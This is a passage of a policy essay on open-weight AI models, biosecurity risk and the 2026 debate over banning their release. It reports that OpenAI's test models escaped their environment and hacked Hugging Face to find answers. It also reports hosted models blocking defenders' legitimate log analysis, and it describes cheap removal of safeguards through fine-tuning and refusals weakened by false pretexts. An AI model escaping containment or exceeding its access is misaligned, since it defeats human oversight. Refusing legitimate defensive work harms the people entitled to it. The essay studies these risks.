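Other proposals in Congress have dealt explicitly with open models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* criticises bipartisan plans to license only low-risk frontier models for open release, arguing that these would make it a crime to upload or even download other models.

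### Whether anyone campaigns against open weights

In August 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, said he knew of no AI safety organisation that makes open weights a centrepiece of its activism, and asked readers to name one. He said a few had proposed policies incompatible with open weights, but that they all treated this as collateral damage.

His first claim fits the campaigns described here. PauseAI, PauseAI US, ControlAI and MIRI all campaign for something broader. Özcan and colleagues did devote a whole report to open-weight models, and complain that people often treat openness as a goal in itself, but their tiered scheme stops short of a ban. Even Anthropic said it had "never advocated for a ban" when it responded to the July 2026 industry letter supporting open weights (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

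The phrase "collateral damage" fits less well, because it suggests that the groups acknowledge the damage. Alexander thinks campaigners should openly admit when a policy would hurt open models as a side effect. PauseAI may be neutral about open weights in its campaigning, but its 2024 and 2025 proposals would have that effect, and neither mentions it. A supporter of open weights could endorse either version without realising that it would stop developers from releasing new models near the frontier.

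### The charge that a pause would help the biggest companies

Advocates of open models often argue that restrictions protect the companies already in the lead. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warned that early proposals for regulating frontier AI would restrict the frontier to a few companies and entrench their dominance. Jeffries, in *It's Time to Fight for Open Source Again*, recalls system administrators who insisted that only proprietary software was safe and that Linux was a dangerous free-for-all. He thinks closed AI companies and "AI doomers" are now making the same argument. In July 2026, Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* cited Mozilla's finding that open models do about a third of the work but earn only 4% of the money, and argued that the fight over open models is about this gap.

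In 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's closed models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and PauseAI welcomed the decision. Another critic, akmaier, criticized PauseAI's position in *What Really Needs a Pause*, arguing that such restrictions could concentrate power and shut out foreign scientists, hospitals and people who defend computer networks, while attackers turned to open or leaked models.

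PauseAI answers the charge partly by denying that the companies invented the risk. It points out in its FAQ that researchers and activists who had no AI products to sell were warning of human extinction in the early 2000s. The group announced its first protest, outside OpenAI, on 5 May 2023, and by its account OpenAI first mentioned the risk in a blog post 17 days later. PauseAI acknowledges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written about the risk on his own blog in 2015, before the company existed. It also thinks companies would rather their customers did not worry about the product.

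The group also rejects concentrating AI development in a single organisation, because greedy or foolish people could take advantage of it. It addresses the opposite worry too, that a pause would let less careful companies catch up with the leaders. It says the pause should last until developers can prove their systems safe, so companies that caught up could not then build unsafe ones.

This is a good defence of PauseAI's motives, and PauseAI has organised protests against the leading companies, including one over promises it says Google DeepMind broke. The defence is less convincing about who would gain from a pause. If companies could keep selling models they had already trained, those with the best models would keep an advantage over anyone without a comparable one. Large companies could also more easily pay for testing and approval. But a pause would deny them the stronger models they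 are now spending heavily to build, and smaller developers could keep improving models below the limits. The critics' charge is therefore stronger against a permanent licensing system, which lets approved companies move ahead, than against a pause that stops all of them.

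## Biosecurity experts who say a capable open model cannot be made safe against pandemic misuse

Some biosecurity experts think nobody should publish the weights of a model that could guide a user through causing a pandemic, because users could remove any built-in safeguard. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has made this argument since 2023. He is known for his work on gene drives, engineered genes that spread through wild populations. He also co-founded SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous biological knowledge, and has worked with Anthropic on such tests. Many of his colleagues share his concern but call for weaker restrictions.

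### How one release could lead to a pandemic

Most weapons do damage in proportion to what the attacker can build or buy, but a contagious virus multiplies on its own and spreads beyond the attacker's control. *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023, with Esvelt as senior author) cites Covid-19, whose variants crossed the world in weeks while countermeasures took more than a year to develop and distribute. A level of misuse that society could tolerate for fraud or even bombs might therefore be far too high for pandemics.

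Very few people can make such a virus today. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 30,000 researchers have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus, and presumably almost none of them want to harm anyone. The fear is that a model could teach the same skills to people who do. Esvelt does not expect other barriers to stop them. *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (Esvelt, 2025), a set of slides for a California State Assembly committee, reports that 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled suspicious test orders. Harvard's Belfer Center is more cautious. It still considers the need for laboratories, trained staff, equipment and experimental validation a real obstacle, though a weaker one than before, and lists open models outside companies' safety systems among the causes.

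Experts disagree about how much laboratory skill a model can teach in words. If making a virus depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that biologists learn at the bench and struggle to write down, a chatbot can't help a novice much. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by the research institute RAND, argue that tacit knowledge matters less than people assume. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives through complex chemistry in 2011 without formal training. They also questioned three models from 2024, including Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B, and found that all three gave accurate guidance on recreating live poliovirus. In a June 2025 draft, they called for better tests of such abilities but thought it might already be too late for the tests to make a difference.

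Those dialogues show that the models could describe the work, but not that a novice could do it. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the chatbots then available did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack beyond what the internet already allowed, and trials by OpenAI and RAND in early 2024 found no significant benefit from using a model. Esvelt accepts that this was arguably true at the time but thinks it was out of date by 2025.

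Models have since become much better at answering questions about practical virology. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, many about why a laboratory experiment has gone wrong. In April 2026 SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a closed model, which scored 52%, higher than any of the human experts who had taken the test. If open models trail closed ones in virology by three to eight months, as they do elsewhere, one would reach that score between July and December 2026.

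A company that hosts a model can watch for misuse. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking its Claude models for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. If they had downloaded an open model instead, its developer would not have known. Training an open model to refuse such requests also offers little protection. Casper and colleagues note that even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, an attack on that scale may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Developers can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but Esvelt points out that a user could restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the model on scientific papers or supply it by pasting the papers into the conversation.

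Finally, the release is permanent and reaches everyone. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* (2026), SecureBio concludes that strong safeguards on closed models bring little practical security if people can freely download a permissive open model that is nearly as capable. SecureBio tested 52 models on 542 biology prompts written by experts. The most cautious closed model refused nearly all the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half, even before anyone had tampered with it.

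The argument also depends on there being people who want to cause a pandemic but have so far been held back by a lack of know-how. Sceptics note that biological attacks have been rare, and that a determined terrorist could take a microbiology degree. Esvelt's side can reply that one success might kill millions, so even a handful of such people would matter. Their number is probably the least certain part of the case.

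### The Llama 2 experiment

The best-known experiment behind the argument dates from 2023. Gopal and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a developer published the weights of a much more capable model with excellent safeguards. No such model existed, so they used Llama-2-70B, then the largest model with public weights, as a stand-in. They had participants say openly that they were bioterrorists, expecting even the weak safeguards of 2023 to catch such blatant requests. The participants put the same questions to Meta's version and to a "Spicy" version that outsiders had trained not to refuse. The researchers had also trained the Spicy version on virology papers, which made no noticeable difference to its abilities.

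The 17 participants ranged from people with no background in biology to graduate students in synthetic biology. They had one to three hours to work out how someone might obtain the 1918 influenza virus, which killed 50 to 100 million people. The researchers chose this virus because most people now have some immunity to it, so its release would probably not start a pandemic.

Meta's version almost always refused. The Spicy version nearly always tried to help, sometimes after remarking on the ethics, and all but one of the participants found it much more useful. Nobody obtained everything they needed, although one person came very close, and several learned that the project was feasible for someone with the right laboratory skills. The researchers themselves could extract all the key information from the Spicy version in under an hour, but they knew what to ask and could recognise its frequent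 errors. Making the Spicy version cost about $200, compared with the researchers' estimate of roughly $3 million to $6 million for training Llama-2-70B.

The main objection is that the study had no comparison group limited to ordinary web search, so nobody can tell whether the Spicy version helped its users more than a search engine would have. The objection mattered because people were already using such evidence to argue for restrictions. *Propaganda or Science*, a critical post on open models and bioterrorism, criticizes a widely praised policy paper for making biological weapons a main support for its conclusion that some models are too dangerous to release openly.

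Gopal and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that they did not claim the information was unattainable elsewhere. Their point was that a model saves people the trouble of finding and understanding it, and that people are more likely to attempt what looks easy. In the online discussion that followed, one of them conceded that a web-search group would have made the study substantially more rigorous, and that it did not show current open models to be a significant added danger in the hands of non-experts. The same researcher maintained that the conclusion about future models still stood. Esvelt's 2025 slides also acknowledge that there was no internet-only group, and say that the aim was to assess uncensored models. (They give the number of participants as 20.)

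The study gave good evidence that safeguards can be removed cheaply, but little evidence of how much harm follows. Its conclusion about future models depends on the expectation that models will improve. Critics said at the time that this argument did not need an experiment. The criticism is fair, though models have since improved much as expected.

Critics also argue that keeping a model closed gives limited protection, because someone learning to make a virus mostly needs answers to ordinary laboratory questions. A closed model will answer these for anyone, since honest researchers ask them too. SecureBio's later work gives some support to both sides. Almost every model it tested answered almost all of the 144 harmless prompts in its BioTIER set, some of which were close to dangerous topics. A model can therefore be strict about the most dangerous questions and still be useful to biologists.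 But SecureBio's own virologists sometimes weakened GPT-5.5's refusals by claiming an innocent purpose for their requests.

Gopal and colleagues proposed legal liability rather than a ban. Anyone who released a model's weights, or failed to keep them secure, would be liable for catastrophic damage that resulted, whoever caused it. Developers would have to carry insurance, as the owners of nuclear power stations do, and insurers would charge more for models with greater biological ability. One critic replied that the proposal amounted to a ban, and that a similar rule in 1995 would have prevented nearly all open-source software. It probably would amount to a ban for models that insurers considered able to help cause a pandemic, and the researchers would hardly object to that, but a model with no ability in biology would be cheap to insure.

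### Esvelt's view in 2025

*Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, March 2025) describes a small test of whether models can reveal threats that are not yet public. The test used mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Shortly before he and other scientists published a report warning that such bacteria could be catastrophic, Esvelt asked twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew of the report, to predict what would happen if someone released mirror bacteria.

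Ten of the twelve used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as well as the web, and averaged 28.5 points out of 100. The two who had only the web averaged 43.5, a difference that was not significant. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36 by the same method. When Esvelt prompted Sonnet himself, trying not to give anything away, it scored 80. Haiku, a smaller model, scored 5 when prompted the same way.

Esvelt suggests that models pass through four stages with any given threat. At first a model cannot reason about the threat. Later it can do so with someone who already knows the answer, then with an expert who does not, and finally with an unskilled user. The work had twelve participants and covered one threat, and he calls it a case study. The stages would be useful as an early warning, since developers who see a model at the second stage have time to add safeguards before the next model reaches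 the third. The warning helps much less if the developer plans to publish the next model's weights.

When Esvelt presented his slides to the California committee on 27 May, he thought a frontier model had already reached the third stage, because it had helped design a new toxin using a biological fact he had not known. He ranked DeepSeek R1, then a leading open-weight model, below it. He wrote that companies had repeatedly patched closed models after testers got dangerous material out of them, whereas open-weight models "cannot be similarly patched, but remain less capable for the moment". If progress continued, he expected models to give attackers substantial help within one to three years, or between mid-2026 and mid-2028.

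Esvelt was much firmer about later models. If they offer world-leading scientific advice, he wrote, sharing their weights seems to create major vulnerabilities "without any foreseeable solutions". But he described withholding a model as the most costly option, and doubted that developers would agree to it without strong evidence of catastrophic harm. Convincing them would almost certainly require disclosing how to cause that harm. The public debate has the same problem, because biosecurity experts keep their most alarming examples secret for good reason, and outsiders then have to take much of the case on trust.

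In the slides, Esvelt suggested regulating through whistleblower protections, mandatory safety tests with published results, and liability, all of which could be limited to large companies. He did not ask California to prohibit open release.

### Experts who want testing or control of data

Esvelt and his 2023 co-authors come closest to firm opposition, though they object to a particular ability rather than to every model near the frontier. Gopal and colleagues wrote that preventing the spread of model weights appeared necessary to avoid mass harm from highly capable AI. In its 2026 publications on BioTIER and GPT-5.5, SecureBio measures the danger and calls for clearer definitions of what a model should refuse, but not for a ban.

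In *The Open-Weight Problem*, Kim (2026) restates the argument for policymakers and asks for a serious discussion of the conditions under which developers should release capable models. Kim's *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* sets out four levels of US action against Chinese open models that might help people build biological weapons. Three would apply only if the government found the risk unacceptable, and Kim hopes that better safeguards will make them unnecessary.

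The RAND paper *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes four kinds of evaluation suited to models that anyone can alter. The researchers reviewed 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, urges the US government to put pandemic-level risks first in its evaluations, because nobody can test a model for every harmful ability. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), wants secure facilities for testing open-weight, closed and specialised models before deployment. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* reported in August 2026 that the White House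 had instead left open-weight models out of its voluntary security testing.

Others would restrict access to biological data. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a RAND report with nine measures, from limits on information to better detection of misuse. The report's lead author, Steph Guerra, told Owens that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds. Guerra supports building large new collections of biological data, but would let only legitimate scientists see the parts most open to misuse. This would limit what future open models could learn, but it would also hinder some research and would not affect data that is already public.

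*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers AI safety in general. It treats the wide spread of open-weight models as inevitable and calls for research on making them safer and on resilience to their risks.

Esvelt and those who want testing disagree less than they appear to. Testing before release protects people only if the developer withholds a model that fails, and if no safeguard survives release, a model with dangerous biological abilities should fail. The two sides would then disagree mainly about how soon models will have such abilities and whether tests can reliably detect them.

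### General models and biological design tools

A ban on releasing near-frontier general models would not cover biological design tools, which also worry biosecurity experts. These tools learn from DNA and protein sequences rather than text, and scientists use them to predict how molecules behave or to design new ones. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* gives Evo 2, whose weights are public, as an example. The main risk from general models is that more people could make a known pathogen, while design tools could help a smaller number of experts make something worse than what exists in nature.

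Most of these tools are already open, and they come largely from academic laboratories that routinely publish their work. Some developers exclude data on dangerous pathogens from training. Researchers from Princeton, SecureBio and other organisations found that harmful knowledge may still persist in models trained this way, and that common techniques can recover it.

Experts have proposed rules for biological design tools that are narrower than a limit on general ability. In December testimony, Jassi Pannu (2025) of Johns Hopkins asked Congress to let CAISI define the small subset of biological models that pose risks to society. She wanted the agency to use benchmarks to track general models and AI agents separately. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes a growing number of companies that let customers use design tools through a website but keep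 the weights and data private.

Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven agents based on general language models and found that they could choose biological tools and begin to operate them, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that experts can use agents to try out far more designs than before, and that agents can help people strip the safeguards from open design tools. The provider of a closed model has a chance to notice misuse and refuse it, but no company can do either when someone runs an open agent with an open design tool on their own hardware.

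## The case against a ban from people who share the worries

Some people who fear AI-assisted pandemics, or a loss of human control over AI, still think a ban on open weights would be a mistake. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks a ban would not address the dangers that worry him most. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, thinks sufficiently capable open models would cause many deaths but might reduce a larger danger. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, favors releasing some models to everyone and others only to vetted researchers. Scott Alexander has argued for waiting. In July 2026, when the US government considered acting against Chinese open models, companies that profit from open weights joined the argument.

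### The events of July 2026

In mid-July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a Chinese model that matched the best American ones in several areas, and promised to publish its weights. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). Staff first tried to analyse the attack with hosted models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands and the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

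The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. With AI they worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, and no stolen credentials left the company. Hugging Face advised others to have ready, before an attack, a capable model they can run themselves, but added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

On 20 July 2026, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* reported that US officials were reviving efforts to keep Chinese open models out of American companies. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on a trade blacklist. The White House had considered letting companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who wanted light regulation stopped these plans, but some of those officials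 had since left. One source told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies approached the administration every three to five months with an idea for banning open models.

The next day OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face. The company had deliberately weakened the models' refusals to test their hacking skills, and the models had escaped the test environment to look for the answers. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) that the incident shows the need for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

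The industry letter followed on 24 July. According to Fortune (2026), it had 25 signatories when Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, shared it in his first post on X. Microsoft later counted more than 270, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, but Anthropic did not sign.

Much of Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is about business. The signatories argue that open weights let startups, hospitals and universities build on advanced models without training their own, that competition lowers prices, and that customers avoid depending on one supplier. On safety, they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can inspect, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They accept that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but want protections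 tied to "real and demonstrated harms".

Firm opponents can answer each safety claim, though not equally well. Programmers who find a fault in open-source software can correct the shared code, and users install the update. But faulty copies of published weights stay in circulation, and an attacker has no reason to switch to a safer version. Opponents can also accept that closed models are dangerous, as MIRI does when it asks for a halt to all frontier development. OpenAI's incident supports that view, although OpenAI could at least deactivate the unreleased model involved.

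Opponents of open release have more trouble answering the claim about defenders. GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, so a ban on near-frontier release might well have covered it. Opponents can point to vetted access, such as Anthropic's arrangement for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-user programme after the attack. But a company would need to be approved before an attack, and would have to send its logs, including any passwords in them, to someone else's servers.

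Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and Anthropic published a statement on open weights at the same time. According to Willison, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government on 28 July to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

The administration had also discussed sanctions and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. It backed off for the time being after the industry protested, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Axios reported on 5 August in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the White House had left open models out of its new AI framework.

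### Anthropic's statement

In the statement from Anthropic, Amodei wrote that his main fear is of an authoritarian government, most likely China's, building more powerful AI than the United States has and using it for conquest or repression. He argued that whether a model's weights are public makes no difference to this danger, and that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He agrees with firm opponents of open release that open models may carry more of this risk, because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. But he thinks banning American businesses from using open models would not reduce the risk, because the people who would misuse them are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses.

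This is a convincing argument against the measures officials were considering, none of which would have kept the weights from someone willing to break US law. It does not apply to what staunch opponents want, which is for developers not to publish such weights in the first place.

Amodei proposed three other measures. He said the United States should stop selling advanced chips to China and crack down on smuggling, and should act against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another developer's model. He would also require all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He wrote that testing should establish whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger, so that nobody has to decide this in advance. He thinks testing would have to be global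 to work and that China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

He agreed with much of the industry letter, including its claims about access and customers' control. But he disputed that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, for example, he worried, as Gopal and colleagues did, that attackers could move much faster than defenders.

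MIRI had already answered the idea of a testing requirement in its 2024 comments to the NTIA, which argued that no test can yet rule out an ability and that anyone can add abilities after release. If Amodei's rule kept models that failed from being published, it would ban the open release of those models, and the two sides would disagree mainly about how much passing a test proves. Both plans also need China's agreement to work worldwide. China would probably agree to Amodei's more readily, because a government gives up much less by promising to test models than by promising to stop building them.

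Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, because it sells access to closed models and loses business when companies can run a comparable open one. The Next Web argues that Anthropic is the only company in the dispute that can point to a direct commercial injury, because the White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Amodei's opposition to a ban that would have helped his company counts in his favour, but controls on chips and distillation would also hold back its Chinese competitors.

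The New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, citing national security. That is compatible with Amodei's statement that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open weights, since a government can restrict particular companies without banning open releases. The letter's signatories had their own interests. Nvidia, for instance, sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, told the newspaper that the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

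### Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths and the benefits

Greenblatt (2025) argues against campaigning for a ban while accepting much of what the biosecurity experts fear. His June 2025 post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, responds to Anthropic's announcement that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. He compares what would happen if models with that ability had public weights with what would happen if only closed models with good safeguards had it.

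He puts Covid-19's death toll at about 30 million, and he thought such open models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. An added chance of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, but his headline estimate is higher, at perhaps 100,000. To reach that number with Covid-sized pandemics alone, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% a year. The difference could also come from two possibilities he mentions, rare attacks that kill far more people than Covid did and one attack inspiring others. He stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, mainly because nobody knows how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are.

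Other estimates are lower, but not far lower. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considered only individuals and very small groups. He estimated how many people have the relevant training, how many of them could make a virus, how many would try each year, and how often an attempt would succeed and start an epidemic. He then supposed that AI enabled an additional 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helped them plan an attack. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed his work and gave their own figures.

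*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 experts and 22 general forecasters about the risk of human-caused epidemics, accidental or deliberate, that kill at least 100,000 people. The median expert's estimate of the annual risk rose by 1.2 percentage points if AI reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Even if every such epidemic killed only 100,000 people, that increase would add 1,200 expected deaths a year, so the survey implies a higher figure.

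| Estimate | Yearly chance of the epidemic in question | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, Covid-scale pandemic | rises by somewhat more than 0.1 points | about 100,000 |
| Righetti, lone attackers | 0.15% to 1.0% | 12,000 |
| Righetti's reviewers, lone attackers | 0.1% to 0.6% | 6,000 |
| *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* | 0.3% to 1.5% | at least 1,200 |

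Only Greenblatt's row isolates the effect of open weights. The others describe what might happen if AI had certain abilities, regardless of how people got access to it. Righetti's 90% range for deaths with AI help is 1,200 to 305,000 a year, so his model doesn't rule out Greenblatt's figure.

Greenblatt valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, which puts the damage from 100,000 deaths a year at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset this with ordinary benefits, open weights would have to raise GDP by about 0.1% to 1% more than the same models would if they were available only through a company's interface. He doubted they would. Someone who worries about pandemics but not about AI takeover could cite him in favour of a ban.

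He nevertheless supported open release because he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity, averaged across the possible outcomes. He thought open models would reduce this danger by helping safety researchers outside the companies and showing the public what AI can do. In a population of about 8.2 billion, 20% is about 1.6 billion expected deaths. Open weights would need to reduce that number by only one part in 16,000 to offset 100,000 deaths.

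But an equally small effect in the wrong direction would double the harm. Open models also help outsiders make AI more capable, which Greenblatt thinks is probably bad. He admits he has not fully justified his view that the net effect is good, since it depends on how much the extra research and public awareness are worth. Nobody can measure either to one part in 16,000, so his conclusion is a judgement about whether open models slightly raise or slightly lower a very large risk.

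Greenblatt concluded that releasing such models was probably better than withholding them, but he would not campaign for release because it would impose "a large tax in blood". He also advised people who mainly fear an AI takeover not to campaign against release, partly because open models are popular and they would lose allies. He still wanted campaigners to hold companies to their safety promises. He wanted companies that release such models to test them properly, remove virology from the training data, and support better screening of DNA orders, which he thought could eliminate most of the risk at this level of ability.

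Greenblatt's conclusion applies only to models within a range of abilities. He expected open weights to become harmful once models could speed up algorithmic progress by about half, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. That is a lower threshold than the fivefold speed-up of AI research that Barnett and Scher of MIRI suggested as one possible test. Greenblatt thought campaigners could mostly ignore these more capable models, because large companies and governments would probably not want to release them. Events in July 2026 give some reason to doubt this, since Moonshot published a model only months behind the frontier and the US government chose not to interfere.

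Firm opponents can object that the people who would die never agreed to the trade. MIRI wrote in 2024 that developers should not be allowed "to impose extreme risks onto the non-consenting public". Greenblatt partly agrees, and called it "unilateral and aggressive" for a company to release such a model unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a citizens' assembly, had made the decision.

They also disagree about precedent. Greenblatt is unpersuaded by the case for an early rule like MIRI's, because campaigners would have to fight hard for a demand they don't much believe in yet, and the gain is doubtful. MIRI avoids part of this objection because it said openly that its rule was meant for later models, but it would still have to win the fight.

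### Safety research without public weights

Greenblatt's argument relies heavily on independent safety research, which MIRI had also counted in favour of opening the models of 2024. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that public weights let outsiders check a developer's claims against the model's behaviour, study internal workings that an ordinary programming interface does not show, and repeat other people's experiments on the same model.

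*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that publishing the weights of some models might enable acute misuse, even with safeguards, but that keeping others closed might hinder science or concentrate a great deal of power. Bengio and colleagues, in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, add that people in poorer regions could lose access to AI's benefits without open weights. They think the benefits of open release may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Firm opponents could accept that, since they object to releasing the strongest models.

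For those models, firm opponents suggest giving researchers access without publishing the weights. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi points out that a company can let researchers examine a model's internals while keeping control of the weights. Greenblatt agrees that better access for safety researchers would substantially reduce the benefits of open weights. But such access requires the company's permission, and a company may be especially reluctant to admit researchers who want to test its claims. A legal duty to provide access would address this better than a voluntary programme.

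Size also limits what researchers gain from the largest open models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and its published files take up 1.56 terabytes, more than fits in the memory of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, already an expensive cluster for a university laboratory. Researchers can rent bigger machines, but many experiments require running a model thousands of times or retraining it repeatedly, which is far cheaper with smaller models. A rule against near-frontier release would leave those smaller models available, but researchers would lose the chance to study abilities and faults that appear only in the strongest models and that may matter most for safety.

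### Tiered release

The Centre for Future Generations proposes levels of access between open and closed to preserve as much of this research as possible. Özcan and colleagues would let developers publish the weights of most models. If a frontier model crossed a defined danger threshold but had clear scientific value, only researchers with verified credentials could download it. This arrangement is based on medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give data to approved scientists who agree to keep it secure. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

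Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and tests. Experts in fields such as biology would help them work out how people might misuse a model. The scheme is meant to replace each company deciding for itself. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in 2025 for extra safety tests. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

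The main weakness of letting verified researchers download the weights is that they can leak. MIRI noted in its 2024 comments that the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model had leaked, and thezvi uses the same case to warn against handing out download links and hoping the recipients keep them private. One careless or dishonest recipient can make a restricted release public. A leak from a medical database also does lasting harm, but it doesn't help a stranger make a virus, as leaked weights might. Sandboxes are safer because the weights never leave the developer's control, but they limit what researchers can do.

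The Centre would allow open release only with evidence that developers can keep the risks in check, a condition close to the one MIRI proposed in 2024. Özcan and colleagues also accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They expect better safeguards to allow more releases over time, while MIRI doubts that anyone can produce the required evidence for a powerful model.

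## Whether irreversibility justifies refusing before harm is shown

The main reason to put the burden of proof on developers, as MIRI and the Centre for Future Generations do, is that release is permanent. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nobody can recall published weights.
2. Nobody knows everything a model can do on the day of its release.
3. Later techniques make the same weights more capable.
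4. A developer who publishes therefore accepts, for good, a risk that nobody can yet measure, while a developer who withholds the weights can still publish them later.

The first premise, that releasing weights is irreversible, is close to certain. MIRI (2024) looked at designs that might keep published weights under control, such as models that run only on particular chips, and thought that without such designs there was probably no way to regain control. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that governments can still act after publication, but only at certain chokepoints.

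The second premise concerns testing. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That is too strong for weak models, since a model that can barely write a paragraph can be cleared without an elaborate test. Companies say much the same as Krueger about models near the frontier. That month Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI conceded in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that its tests of the gpt-oss models might have underestimated what the models could do.

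### Models that improved after release

Kimi K2.5 is a well-documented example of the third premise. Moonshot published its weights in January 2026, and Cursor, a company that makes programming software, trained the model further on a large body of code and then on simulated programming jobs. In March, Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compared the resulting model, Composer 2, with Kimi K2.5. On Cursor's own benchmark, drawn from its engineers' work, the score rose from 36.0% to 61.3%, above the 58.2% of Claude Opus 4.6. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, it rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor measured a rise from 65.1% to 73.7%, but Moonshot had reported 73.0% for Kimi K2.5, so most of that gain may come from how Cursor ran the test.

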